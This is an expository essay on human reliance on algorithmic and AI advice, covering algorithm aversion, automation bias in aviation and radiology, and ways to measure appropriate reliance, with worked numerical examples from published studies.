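Overconfidence explains this better. Participants were more confident in their own estimate than in another participant's (2.86 against 2.53 on the study's scale), although participants can't on average be more accurate than each other. But overconfidence doesn't explain everything. On average, participants were considerably more confident in the algorithm than in themselves, yet a third still chose their own estimate. Logg and colleagues cite other research in which people followed their intuition while admitting that a different answer was more likely to be right.

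Another theory is that people fear bad advice more than they value good advice, so they treat an unknown advisor much like a poor one. Bailey and colleagues offer only weak support for this theory. They cite their finding that weights for poor and neutral advisors "did not differ", but their regression found a significant difference between the two (p = 0.037).

Discounting advice may also be sensible caution. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter by Jaquiery, argues that people discount advice in the laboratory out of a habit that protects them elsewhere, where some advisors are careless and others have interests of their own. In one of the chapter's experiments, participants placed historical events on a timeline with help from two advisors. They were told that one would always give its best advice and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them, but both advisors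 produced their advice in the same way. Participants rated the honesty of each piece of advice before giving their final answer. When they rated the advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first advisor and 0.48 if it came from the second.

Only 17 people remained in the analysis, and 15 in that comparison, though an earlier run of the same experiment had the same result. The weight of 0.67 suggests that people discount advice much less than usual once they are sure the advisor means well. But that weight was probably still too low. Participants' first answers were off by about 19 years on average and the advice by about 8, so the best weight was around 0.85 if the errors were independent. Caution about an advisor's intentions therefore explains part of the discounting, and something like overconfidence may explain the rest.

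An AI system has no interests to protect, but the organisation that deploys it may have some. A doctor whose hospital wants shorter stays has a reason to doubt an AI that recommends discharging a patient, even when the advice is correct. In such a case the deployer has helped to create the distrust, and the doctor is less to blame for it. (People also have motives for taking advice that have nothing to do with accuracy, such as having someone to share the blame.)

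### After the algorithm makes a mistake

*Algorithm aversion* means using advice less because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The best-known evidence for it comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and used real students' applications to predict how well each student had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

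Participants first went through a practice stage, which differed between four groups:

- One group made 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out.
- One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and how they turned out.
- One group saw both their own results and the model's.
- One group had no practice.

Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

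The model was the better choice in every group. Among people who saw both sets of results in practice, the model was off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than people who had not, and this was true even of those who had seen it beat them. The researchers found the same pattern when the human forecaster was a stranger, and again when the task was to rank states by airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice the model's. (In one of the two airline studies, the effect was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model win.)

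Watching the model forecast reduced people's confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale. Watching their own forecasts go wrong reduced their confidence in themselves by less, from 2.70 to 2.47, and that drop could be due to chance. Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, since the researchers had described it as sophisticated and an average error of 23 percentiles is large. But the human forecaster they could choose instead was worse, and even people who were equally confident in both mostly chose the human.

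A radiologist who has seen an algorithm wrongly flag several scans has good reason to doubt its next flag. That doubt becomes algorithm aversion if the radiologist would doubt a colleague with the same record less, or gives their own reading more weight than their past accuracy justifies.

### The same advice with a different label

Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*, in people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In each of three experiments, participants who answered the same question saw the same advice, the average of earlier participants' answers. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from people and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

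| Task | Participants | Weight if "from people" | Weight if "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict the chart position of songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict whether one stranger would like another | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The researchers asked 119 academics, most of them recruited through a mailing list for scholars of judgment and decision-making, to predict the result of the matchmaking experiment. On average, the academics expected participants to give 14 percentage points less weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from other people. Participants actually gave the algorithm's advice about 11 points more weight.

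This is consistent with the 2015 studies. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in those studies who had never seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. Their own participants likewise got no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy.

People who prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's can still give it far too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, the advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The best weight for advice from one person of ordinary ability is 0.5. If the errors of the 314 people are independent, the variance of their average is 1/314 of one person's, so the best weight is 314/315, or practically 1. By these standards, participants underweighted the person's advice by 0.26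 and the algorithm's by 0.66.

### Experts discount both

Algorithm appreciation was weaker among experts. Logg and colleagues put four questions to 301 members of the public and 70 professionals in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors. One was the photograph question, and the other three asked for the probability of events such as Britain formally starting to leave the EU by a certain date. The public again gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted advice with either label, so their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice had the algorithm label.

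The evidence on accuracy, however, comes from only three forecasts. In one of them, the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that did happen, so people who ignored it may have been more accurate. With so few questions, replacing one or two could have made the professionals look wise. The evidence that they adjusted their estimates less in response to advice is stronger than the evidence that this made them less accurate.

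Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis also complicates the contrast between professionals and the public. They separated whether people adopted advice outright from how far they moved toward it when they compromised. Both groups were more likely to adopt advice outright if it came from an algorithm, but the advice's labelled source had little effect on how far people moved when they compromised. So experts may share the public's preference for algorithms but be much more attached to their own first answers. This would fit the medical trials described earlier, in which students gained a great deal from an LLM and experienced doctors gained little.

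### A little control

If people avoid algorithms because they want to be able to step in, they might use them more when they can change the output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* with 288 people who predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. The researchers told them that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then chose between using the model and relying only on their own forecasts. When they could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

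The size of the permitted change hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a later study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 5 or 10 percentiles, and to 68% when they could adjust it by only 2. Participants who chose an adjustable model typically used about half to two-thirds of the adjustment they were allowed. People offered an adjustable model also made more accurate forecasts than people offered the fixed one, because more of them used the model.

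This seemingly easy way for a developer to get correct advice accepted doesn't transfer well to decisions like the radiologist's, because nobody can adjust a flag by 2%. A radiologist with the final say can reverse the AI completely in whichever cases they choose. Dietvorst and colleagues tested something close to that by letting one group overrule the model on up to 10 of 20 forecasts, by any amount. This option was just as popular as small adjustments, with 73% choosing the model in the first study and 77% in a second. But in the second study these participants were no more accurate than people offered the fixed model, partly because some of them made large changes to the forecasts they overruled.

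In the first of these studies, participants knew the model's average error, but they chose whether to use the model before making any forecasts themselves, so they couldn't know their own average error. Someone who turns down a model that is off by 17.5 percentiles on average may think they can do better. To correct that belief, a deployer would have to measure how well its staff do without the AI and tell them.

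### When people prefer a person

Two large meta-analyses published in 2025 examine why some studies find aversion to algorithms and others find appreciation. Both report results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If ratings are normally distributed, a *d* of 0.5 means that a random rating from the higher group is higher than a random rating from the lower group about 64% of the time. For a *d* of 0.2, which is a small difference, the figure is about 56%.

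Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, analysed 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task does not need to take account of what is special about the individual. People preferred AI when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and preferred humans, more strongly, when either failed (*d* = −0.50). According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and to resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

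The first condition is not very surprising, since it amounts to people preferring whichever advisor they think is better. The second is more informative because it implies that telling a patient how accurate an AI is may not persuade them. The patient can accept the figure and still believe that their own case is different. Sometimes they will be right, since a patient with two rare diseases may be unlike anyone in the AI's training data. But a patient whose case is ordinary may reject correct advice for a reason unrelated to its quality.

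Participants in the matchmaking experiment gave the algorithm more weight even though romantic attraction seems very personal, perhaps because they were predicting a stranger's tastes. A third meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they were only evaluating it as bystanders. The preference for humans was also weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Many laboratory tasks, such as guessing a stranger's weight, have little personal relevance, so they may make people look more open to AI than they would be about their own health.

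*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) covered 440 results from 76,142 people and found mild aversion to AI overall (*d* = −0.21). The aversion has weakened over time and was close to zero in the most recent studies, especially when researchers asked how competent people thought the AI was. It also tended to be smaller in more realistic studies. The human's expertise seems to matter too, since people preferred a human expert to AI but had no preference between AI and a layperson. This helps explain the results of Logg and colleagues, whose human advisors were mostly ordinary participants.

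The two analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people reacted most negatively to AI with a physical body, while Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. Zehnle and colleagues' finding may be less reliable, because only 13 of their 440 results concern robots.

A more serious limit is that the studies Zehnle and colleagues pooled appeared between 2002 and 2023, so few can have involved anything like the chatbots that more than a billion people now use. If the trend has continued, people who reject correct advice are increasingly likely to do so out of confidence in their own opinion rather than general distrust of AI.

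### Radiologists and shared evidence

Most of these experiments used members of the public and questions that mattered little to them. The experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) is closer to the brain-scan case. Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions did not reliably improve them.

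The researchers compared what the radiologists did with what an ideal reasoner would have done with the same information, and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own reading, which is egocentric discounting by experts in their own field. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

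The second error matters because the formula for the best weight assumes independent errors. Suppose again that the judge's errors have a spread of 20 and the advisor's a spread of 10, but that the errors now have a correlation of 0.5. The general formula subtracts the covariance, which is 0.5 × 20 × 10 = 100, from the top of the fraction and twice that from the bottom:

w = (400 − 100) / (400 + 100 − 200) = 1

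The judge should now copy the advice, because their own estimate no longer adds anything useful. A judge who assumes the errors are independent will give the advice a weight of 0.8 and end with an error variance of 112, compared with 100 for copying. One who moves only 39% of the way toward the advice ends with 212. When a person and an AI tend to make the same mistakes, discounting the more accurate of the two therefore adds more error than it would if their mistakes were unrelated.

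Radiologists can still have good reason not to copy AI predictions, since they often have information the AI lacks, such as the patient's history, and many of them may be more accurate than the product they are using. But to combine their own judgment with the AI's correctly, they must estimate how accurate each is and how far their errors overlap, which is a lot to ask of someone reading scans all day. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists get better at this, it would usually be best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than both. Only the hospital can make that choice. If it gives radiologists a prediction and leaves them to work out how much to rely on it, it shares responsibility for the correct predictions they undervalue.

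## Automation bias: accepting machine advice without checking

The radiologists in that experiment gave the AI too little weight, but people can also err through *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for themselves. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who tested pilots of planes with computerised cockpits in the 1990s, described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

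Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a radiologist reports a bleed because the software flagged a harmless calcification. An *omission error* is missing something because the software did not flag it, such as a small bleed on a scan.

In both examples the machine was wrong, so neither is misuse of correct advice. But accepting advice without checking can also lead people to misuse correct advice, and attempts to break the habit can make them reject advice they should have followed.

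### When not checking is reasonable

*Complacency* is monitoring an automated process too little, as when a control-room operator stops looking at the dials because the plant seems to run itself. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) points out that complacency overlaps with automation bias, because someone who accepts a recommendation without looking at the evidence has also stopped monitoring. But a person can look at all the evidence and still side with the machine, which is automation bias without complacency.

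Accepting advice unchecked can also be the right policy. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 cases, and a doctor who checks every answer catches half of those errors but wrongly overturns 3% of the 980 correct answers. The checking removes 10 errors and adds 29, so it does more harm than good unless the errors it removes are about three times as serious as the ones it adds. Something like this may happen in practice, since a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted in Medical Economics, found that doctors working with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

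The calculation changes if a better check is available. If the doctor can compare each answer with a reliable blood test, checking might catch all 20 errors without overturning any correct answers. Whether someone deferred sensibly therefore depends on how good the available check was and how much time, effort or money it would have taken.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

Some early experiments gave people a nearly perfect way to check a machine's advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes one in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail, but said the gauges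 and map were always right.

Of the 100 events, the aid dealt correctly with 88, stayed silent about 6 and gave wrong instructions on 6. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the error.

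Yet the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If students had treated a less reliable aid the same way, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it had announced 81% of events when it had announced 94%, yet they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Those who felt the aid let them offload responsibility for watching the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds. The students with the aid were no better at following the target, so they do not seem to have been saving their attention for that task.

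Skitka's group then tested several remedies on 144 students. Working with a second crew member did not measurably reduce either kind of error, although the second person also had to do arithmetic to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction didn't help, and neither did telling students that they must check. Explaining the two errors and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, but had no measurable effect on omissions. A hospital therefore can't assume that a second reader and a reminder to verify are enough to prevent these errors.

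Real pilots are also susceptible. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pilots used an automated aid to respond to ice on the wings or tail. They made more correct decisions when the aid was right, but did worse than pilots without an aid when it was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted its advice.

### Looking without seeing

Some people make commission errors even after checking the machine's advice. Manzey and colleagues had engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an aid offered a diagnosis, and students could call up readings to test it. In the first of two experiments, 18 students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had skipped at least one of the necessary readings, but the other 11 had called up all of them, and the data plainly contradicted the aid.

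In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation immediately after each student's decision and asked what the readings had been. Of the 88 students, 11 had followed the wrong diagnosis. Five of those had called up all the readings they needed to check it, but four of the five could not recall them correctly. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect.

The numbers are small, but they matter for establishing fault after an accident. A computer log can show that a radiologist opened every image, but not that they took in what was there. A radiologist who opened the images without taking them in may sincerely remember having checked. That lapse of attention seems less blameworthy than deciding not to check.

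People can also mistake agreement with a machine for a check on their own judgment. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, summarises research by Rosbach and colleagues on pathologists who estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate, it reinforced the mistake. Agreement should reassure people less when they and the AI tend to make the same errors, as with the X-rays.

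### Radiologists and mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories on a standard scale that helps determine what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, established the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

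| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate (11 people) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5 people) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

It is unclear how much of the drop the suggestions caused. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers did not compare these results with readings made without AI, and the 12 mammograms may have been harder than the rest. But a difference in difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 80% to 20%.

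The radiologists also rejected correct suggestions. They chose a different category for about a fifth of the mammograms on which the suggestion was right. Someone who had copied every suggestion would have got 28 of the 40 right, or 70%, which is better than the average in either of the less experienced groups. So in an experiment known for showing that radiologists trust AI too much, most of them would have scored higher by trusting it completely. (This counts all errors as equal, which they are not for patients.)

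A more recent study found omission errors without commission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham had ten readers assess 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked at these images slightly less closely.

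But when the AI wrongly flagged a healthy mammogram, readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases, compared with 21% when they read alone. The product showed a suspicion score with each flag, and in the one false alarm AuntMinnie illustrates, the scores were only 10% and 35%. Low scores like these may have reassured readers about something that had worried them when they read alone. The researchers suggest that developers focus on missing fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss false flags anyway. This would be risky if it meant many more flags, because of the cry-wolf effect and because cases with four or more flags already took longer to read.

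How often people follow wrong advice varies widely. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

### Doctors with a chatbot

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically would still follow its mistakes. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

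Doctors offered error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose recommendations included errors, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Doctors in the error-free group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

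If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the unadjusted difference on those cases was about 23 points. But automation bias may not account for all of that difference. No group worked without AI, so the comparison combines the harm from wrong recommendations with the loss of the help that correct ones gave the other group. Some doctors may also have spotted a planted error and then distrusted a correct recommendation. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial does not show that it was useless.

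People may keep trusting a wrong recommendation even after checking it against results. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by Viñas and colleagues in which doctors judged a treatment for an invented disease. An AI had wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to the treatment and others as less so. In the first experiment, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors judged it more effective in those labelled highly sensitive. In the second, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, and doctors still made the same mistake. Laypeople had made much the same mistake in an earlier study.

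A user who is sometimes misled may still be better off with the AI. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. The rankings improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups gave the AI higher ratings for influence than students whose accuracy stayed the same. The researchers took this as a sign that students could not reliably tell good influence from bad, but it is weak evidence for that, because the students were rating how much the AI had influenced them, and a misled student could truthfully report a large influence.

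### How the habit spoils correct advice

Suppose software correctly reports no bleed on a scan, and the reassured radiologist skims the rest and misses a skull fracture, which the software was never built to detect. The advice was right, but the radiologist made an omission error by treating the answer to one question as an assessment of the whole scan. The eye-tracking results make this kind of error plausible, since readers looked less closely where the AI had marked nothing, but those readers were missing cancers that the AI was supposed to find.

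A run of right answers can have a similar effect. Suppose a dosing tool gives the standard adult dose of a drug, with a note that the dose is for patients with healthy kidneys. For fifty patients the note makes no difference, and the doctor stops reading it. The next patient has kidney failure, so the standard dose is an overdose. The doctor was warned and deserves some blame for ignoring the note. But the developer chose to print the same note for every patient, much like the "Verify" that had no measurable effect on Skitka's students. If the tool had access to the patient's kidney results, it could have shown the warning only for patients with kidney problems.

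A short run of correct advice may be enough to make people careless. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, some students received 5 correct diagnoses in the final run before the aid failed and others received about 20, but there was no measurable difference in how many followed the wrong diagnosis. Students who had seen the aid fail before were less likely to follow it (4.5%, compared with 20.4% of those who had not).

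### "Trust it more" and "be sceptical"

These results suggest that it helps to show people a machine's mistakes during training. But in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing a model make mistakes made people less willing to use it, even when it forecast better than they did. A likely reason is that students in the space-capsule simulation who distrusted the aid could check its diagnoses more carefully. The forecasters had nothing to check the model against, so if they distrusted it, they could only reject it.

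When people can't check an AI's advice, anything that changes how much they trust it in general affects correct and incorrect advice alike. Suppose an AI is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, and its users can't tell which 900. If they accept 95% of its advice, they reject 45 correct answers and accept 95 wrong ones. If a warning makes them more sceptical and they accept only 60%, they reject 360 correct answers and accept 60 wrong ones. The warning prevents 35 commission errors but causes 315 more rejections of correct advice. That could be worthwhile if a commission error might kill someone and a rejection only leads to an extra test, but for most decisions it would not be.

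People sometimes reject correct advice from a machine more often than they accept incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found this pattern in both groups it tested. In that experiment, 1,592 members of the US public followed an AI's incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. The balance between the two errors in any such experiment depends partly on how often the AI is right, and this one did not measure omission errors.

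If a hospital tells its staff to trust the AI, it has weak grounds for blaming them when they accept one of the AI's mistakes. The same is true if it tells them to be sceptical and they reject correct advice. Many organisations will be tempted to give both instructions, asking staff to use the AI's advice and always exercise their own judgement. Whatever goes wrong, the organisation can then say that the user disobeyed one of the instructions, even though neither would have told the user what to do in that case.

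Information about the particular case is more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the combined assessments of three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it can't show how much the traffic light contributed. The single score across all six cases also doesn't show whether doctors rejected more wrong recommendations or made better use of correct ones.

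## Defining and measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers can tell whether people have become better at rejecting wrong advice or at following correct advice only if they count the two separately. This matters for responsibility too, since a hospital that gets its staff to follow an AI more often has not necessarily helped them notice its mistakes.

### Four outcomes

*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is correct and overriding it when it is wrong. Overriding correct advice is under-reliance, and following wrong advice is over-reliance.

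Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) counted all four in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or assessed used cars. Each participant looked at 16 listings with photographs and technical details and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had already given its opinion on each car, and three car experts had determined the right answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right about exactly 75% of them.

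Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, which consisted of 20.8% in which it was right and 9.7% in which it was wrong. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| Share of all trials | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant followed the advice | 54.2% | 15.3% | 69.5% |
| Participant overrode the advice | 20.8% | 9.7% | 30.5% |
| Total | 75% | 25% | 100% |

Participants therefore followed correct advice 72% of the time (54.2/75) and wrong advice 61% of the time (15.3/25). They decided appropriately in 54.2 + 9.7 = 63.9% of trials. If they had followed the AI every time, they would have been right in 75%.

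With only two possible answers, an override is worth making if the advice is more likely to be wrong than right. When these participants overrode the AI, it was wrong only 32% of the time (9.7/30.5), which is still slightly better than chance. If they had overridden the same number of trials at random, they would have been right in about 60% of all trials, 15 percentage points lower than if they had always followed the AI. Their ability to pick out wrong advice recovered about 4 of those points.

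### Following more without discriminating better

Mishra and colleagues showed the advice in four ways. The simplest display gave only the AI's overall opinion. The fullest also gave separate opinions based on the photographs and on the technical details, with an explanation for each opinion. Participants with the simplest display were right in 61.8% of trials, and those with the fullest in 66.9%.

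The fuller display mainly made people agree with the AI more, whether its advice was right or wrong. They followed 77.4% of the correct advice, up from 67.8%, and 64.6% of the wrong advice, up from 56.2%.

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Applied to advice, it assumes that each piece seems more or less credible to the user, who follows it if its credibility is above some threshold. Correct advice seems more credible on average, but some incorrect advice seems credible too. The distance between the average credibility of correct and incorrect advice measures *discrimination*, the user's ability to tell them apart. Lowering the threshold makes the user follow more of both kinds without changing this distance.

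If both sets of impressions follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the distance in standard deviations is

d′ = z(share of correct advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the simplest display, d′ is 0.462 − 0.156, or about 0.31. For the fullest, it is 0.752 − 0.375, or about 0.38. The difference between these two displays could easily be due to chance. The two intermediate displays give 0.24 and 0.33, so participants told correct advice from wrong advice about equally badly with all four. At a d′ of 0.31, a randomly chosen piece of correct advice seems more credible than a randomly chosen piece of wrong advice only about 59% of the time.

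Accuracy rose because the threshold fell and the AI was usually right. If the AI had been wrong in 75% of trials, the same change would have made participants less accurate.

The theory also gives the best threshold for a user with a given level of discrimination. The figures below assume, as in the experiment, that the AI is right 75% of the time and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

| Discrimination (d′) | Trials overridden at the best threshold | Right decisions |
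|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | practically none | 75% |
| 1 | 11% | 78% |
| 2 | 21% | 87% |
| Perfect | 25% | 100% |

Participants overrode the AI more often than someone who could spot all of its mistakes would have. Given their actual ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, they should hardly ever have overridden it.

Participants followed the AI more when they saw that its two separate opinions agreed. Displaying matching opinions raised the share of correct advice followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the share of wrong advice followed from 62.5% to 75.0%. Displaying conflicting opinions made practically no difference. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its opinions agreed, but participants could not have known this, and they never found out whether their answers were right. Agreement may well be a good sign of accuracy outside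 the experiment, but both opinions came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

### Starting from the user's own answer

Someone who follows correct advice may have changed their mind, or may have thought the same all along. To tell these apart, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's. They then calculate two ratios from the cases in which one of the two answers is right and the other is wrong:

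- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after receiving correct advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of correct first answers that people keep after receiving wrong advice.

Schemmer and colleagues tried these measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose reviews on which the AI was right half the time. Among participants who saw the AI's answer without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. They took the second figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

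When the AI was wrong, participants kept 71.9% of their correct answers and gave up the other 28.1%. They gave up 29.6% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. They were about equally likely to switch in either case, as people would be if they could not tell good advice from bad. This suggests that their self-reliance was high simply because they seldom changed their minds.

Neither ratio means much without the other. People who copy every AI answer have a relative AI reliance of 100%, and people who ignore the AI have a relative self-reliance of 100%. Both ratios can change even if people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice doesn't. For example, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, which is what we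 would expect if people just followed the AI more.

Relative AI reliance covers only correct advice that contradicts a wrong first answer, and relative self-reliance covers only wrong advice that contradicts a correct one. Both measures leave out cases where the AI agrees with the user, although agreement can do harm. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed teams of experienced trivia players who gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs and then gave a final answer. Overall, the teams seldom failed to take correct advice, but when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of under-reliance was 64.5%. The measures also leave out cases where everyone is wrong at first and discussion leads to a new, correct answer. This happened in 5.5% of the cases where neither the trivia team nor the AIs had started with the correct answer.

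A ratio also doesn't show how many cases it is based on. A radiologist who is initially wrong about 10 scans in 1,000, and who ignores correct advice on all 10, has a relative AI reliance of zero. A colleague who is initially wrong about 100 scans and accepts correct advice on half of them scores 50% but makes 50 avoidable mistakes. Anyone judging them by this ratio alone would wrongly blame the first radiologist more, who made only 10 avoidable mistakes.

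Researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured it and found several competing approaches. In 20 of the studies, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice, and in 20 the participants were novices. At work, people often see the AI's output first, so they may behave differently.

### Separating two kinds of loss

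A deeper problem with the usual definition of appropriate reliance is that it depends on whether the advice people followed was correct, when they could judge only whether it was well founded.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare a user with an ideal reasoner who has the same information. Suppose that a radiologist and an AI disagree about 100 scans, half of them sharp and half blurred:

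| | AI right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sharp scans | 45 | 5 |
| 50 blurred scans | 15 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Always following the AI gets 60 of the 100 scans right, which is the *baseline*, the score of the better source alone. An ideal reasoner follows the AI on the 50 sharp scans and the radiologist on the 50 blurred ones, and gets 45 + 35 = 80 right, which is the *benchmark*. Because the ideal reasoner follows the AI on half the scans, the appropriate level of reliance is 50%.

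The radiologist follows the AI on 70 scans but takes no notice of whether they are blurred. On average this gets 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 right. To see where the other 26 went, Guo and colleagues calculate how well an ideal reasoner would do if they too had to follow the AI exactly 70 times. They would follow it on all 50 sharp scans and 20 of the blurred ones, and get 45 + 6 + 21 = 72 right. This splits the loss in two, and Guo and colleagues express each part as a share of the 20 scans by which the benchmark exceeds the baseline:

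- The *reliance loss*, from following the AI too often or too seldom, is (80 − 72)/20 = 0.4.
- The *discrimination loss*, from following it on the wrong scans, is (72 − 54)/20 = 0.9.

By this definition the radiologist over-relies on the AI, since 70% is more than 50%. But the hospital would make things worse by telling them to follow it less. If they followed it on 50 scans chosen at random, they would rely on it exactly as often as they should and get only 50 right, whereas following it every time would get 60 right. The radiologist needs to know that the AI is bad at blurred scans, which the hospital or the developer could learn from its records much more easily than one radiologist could.

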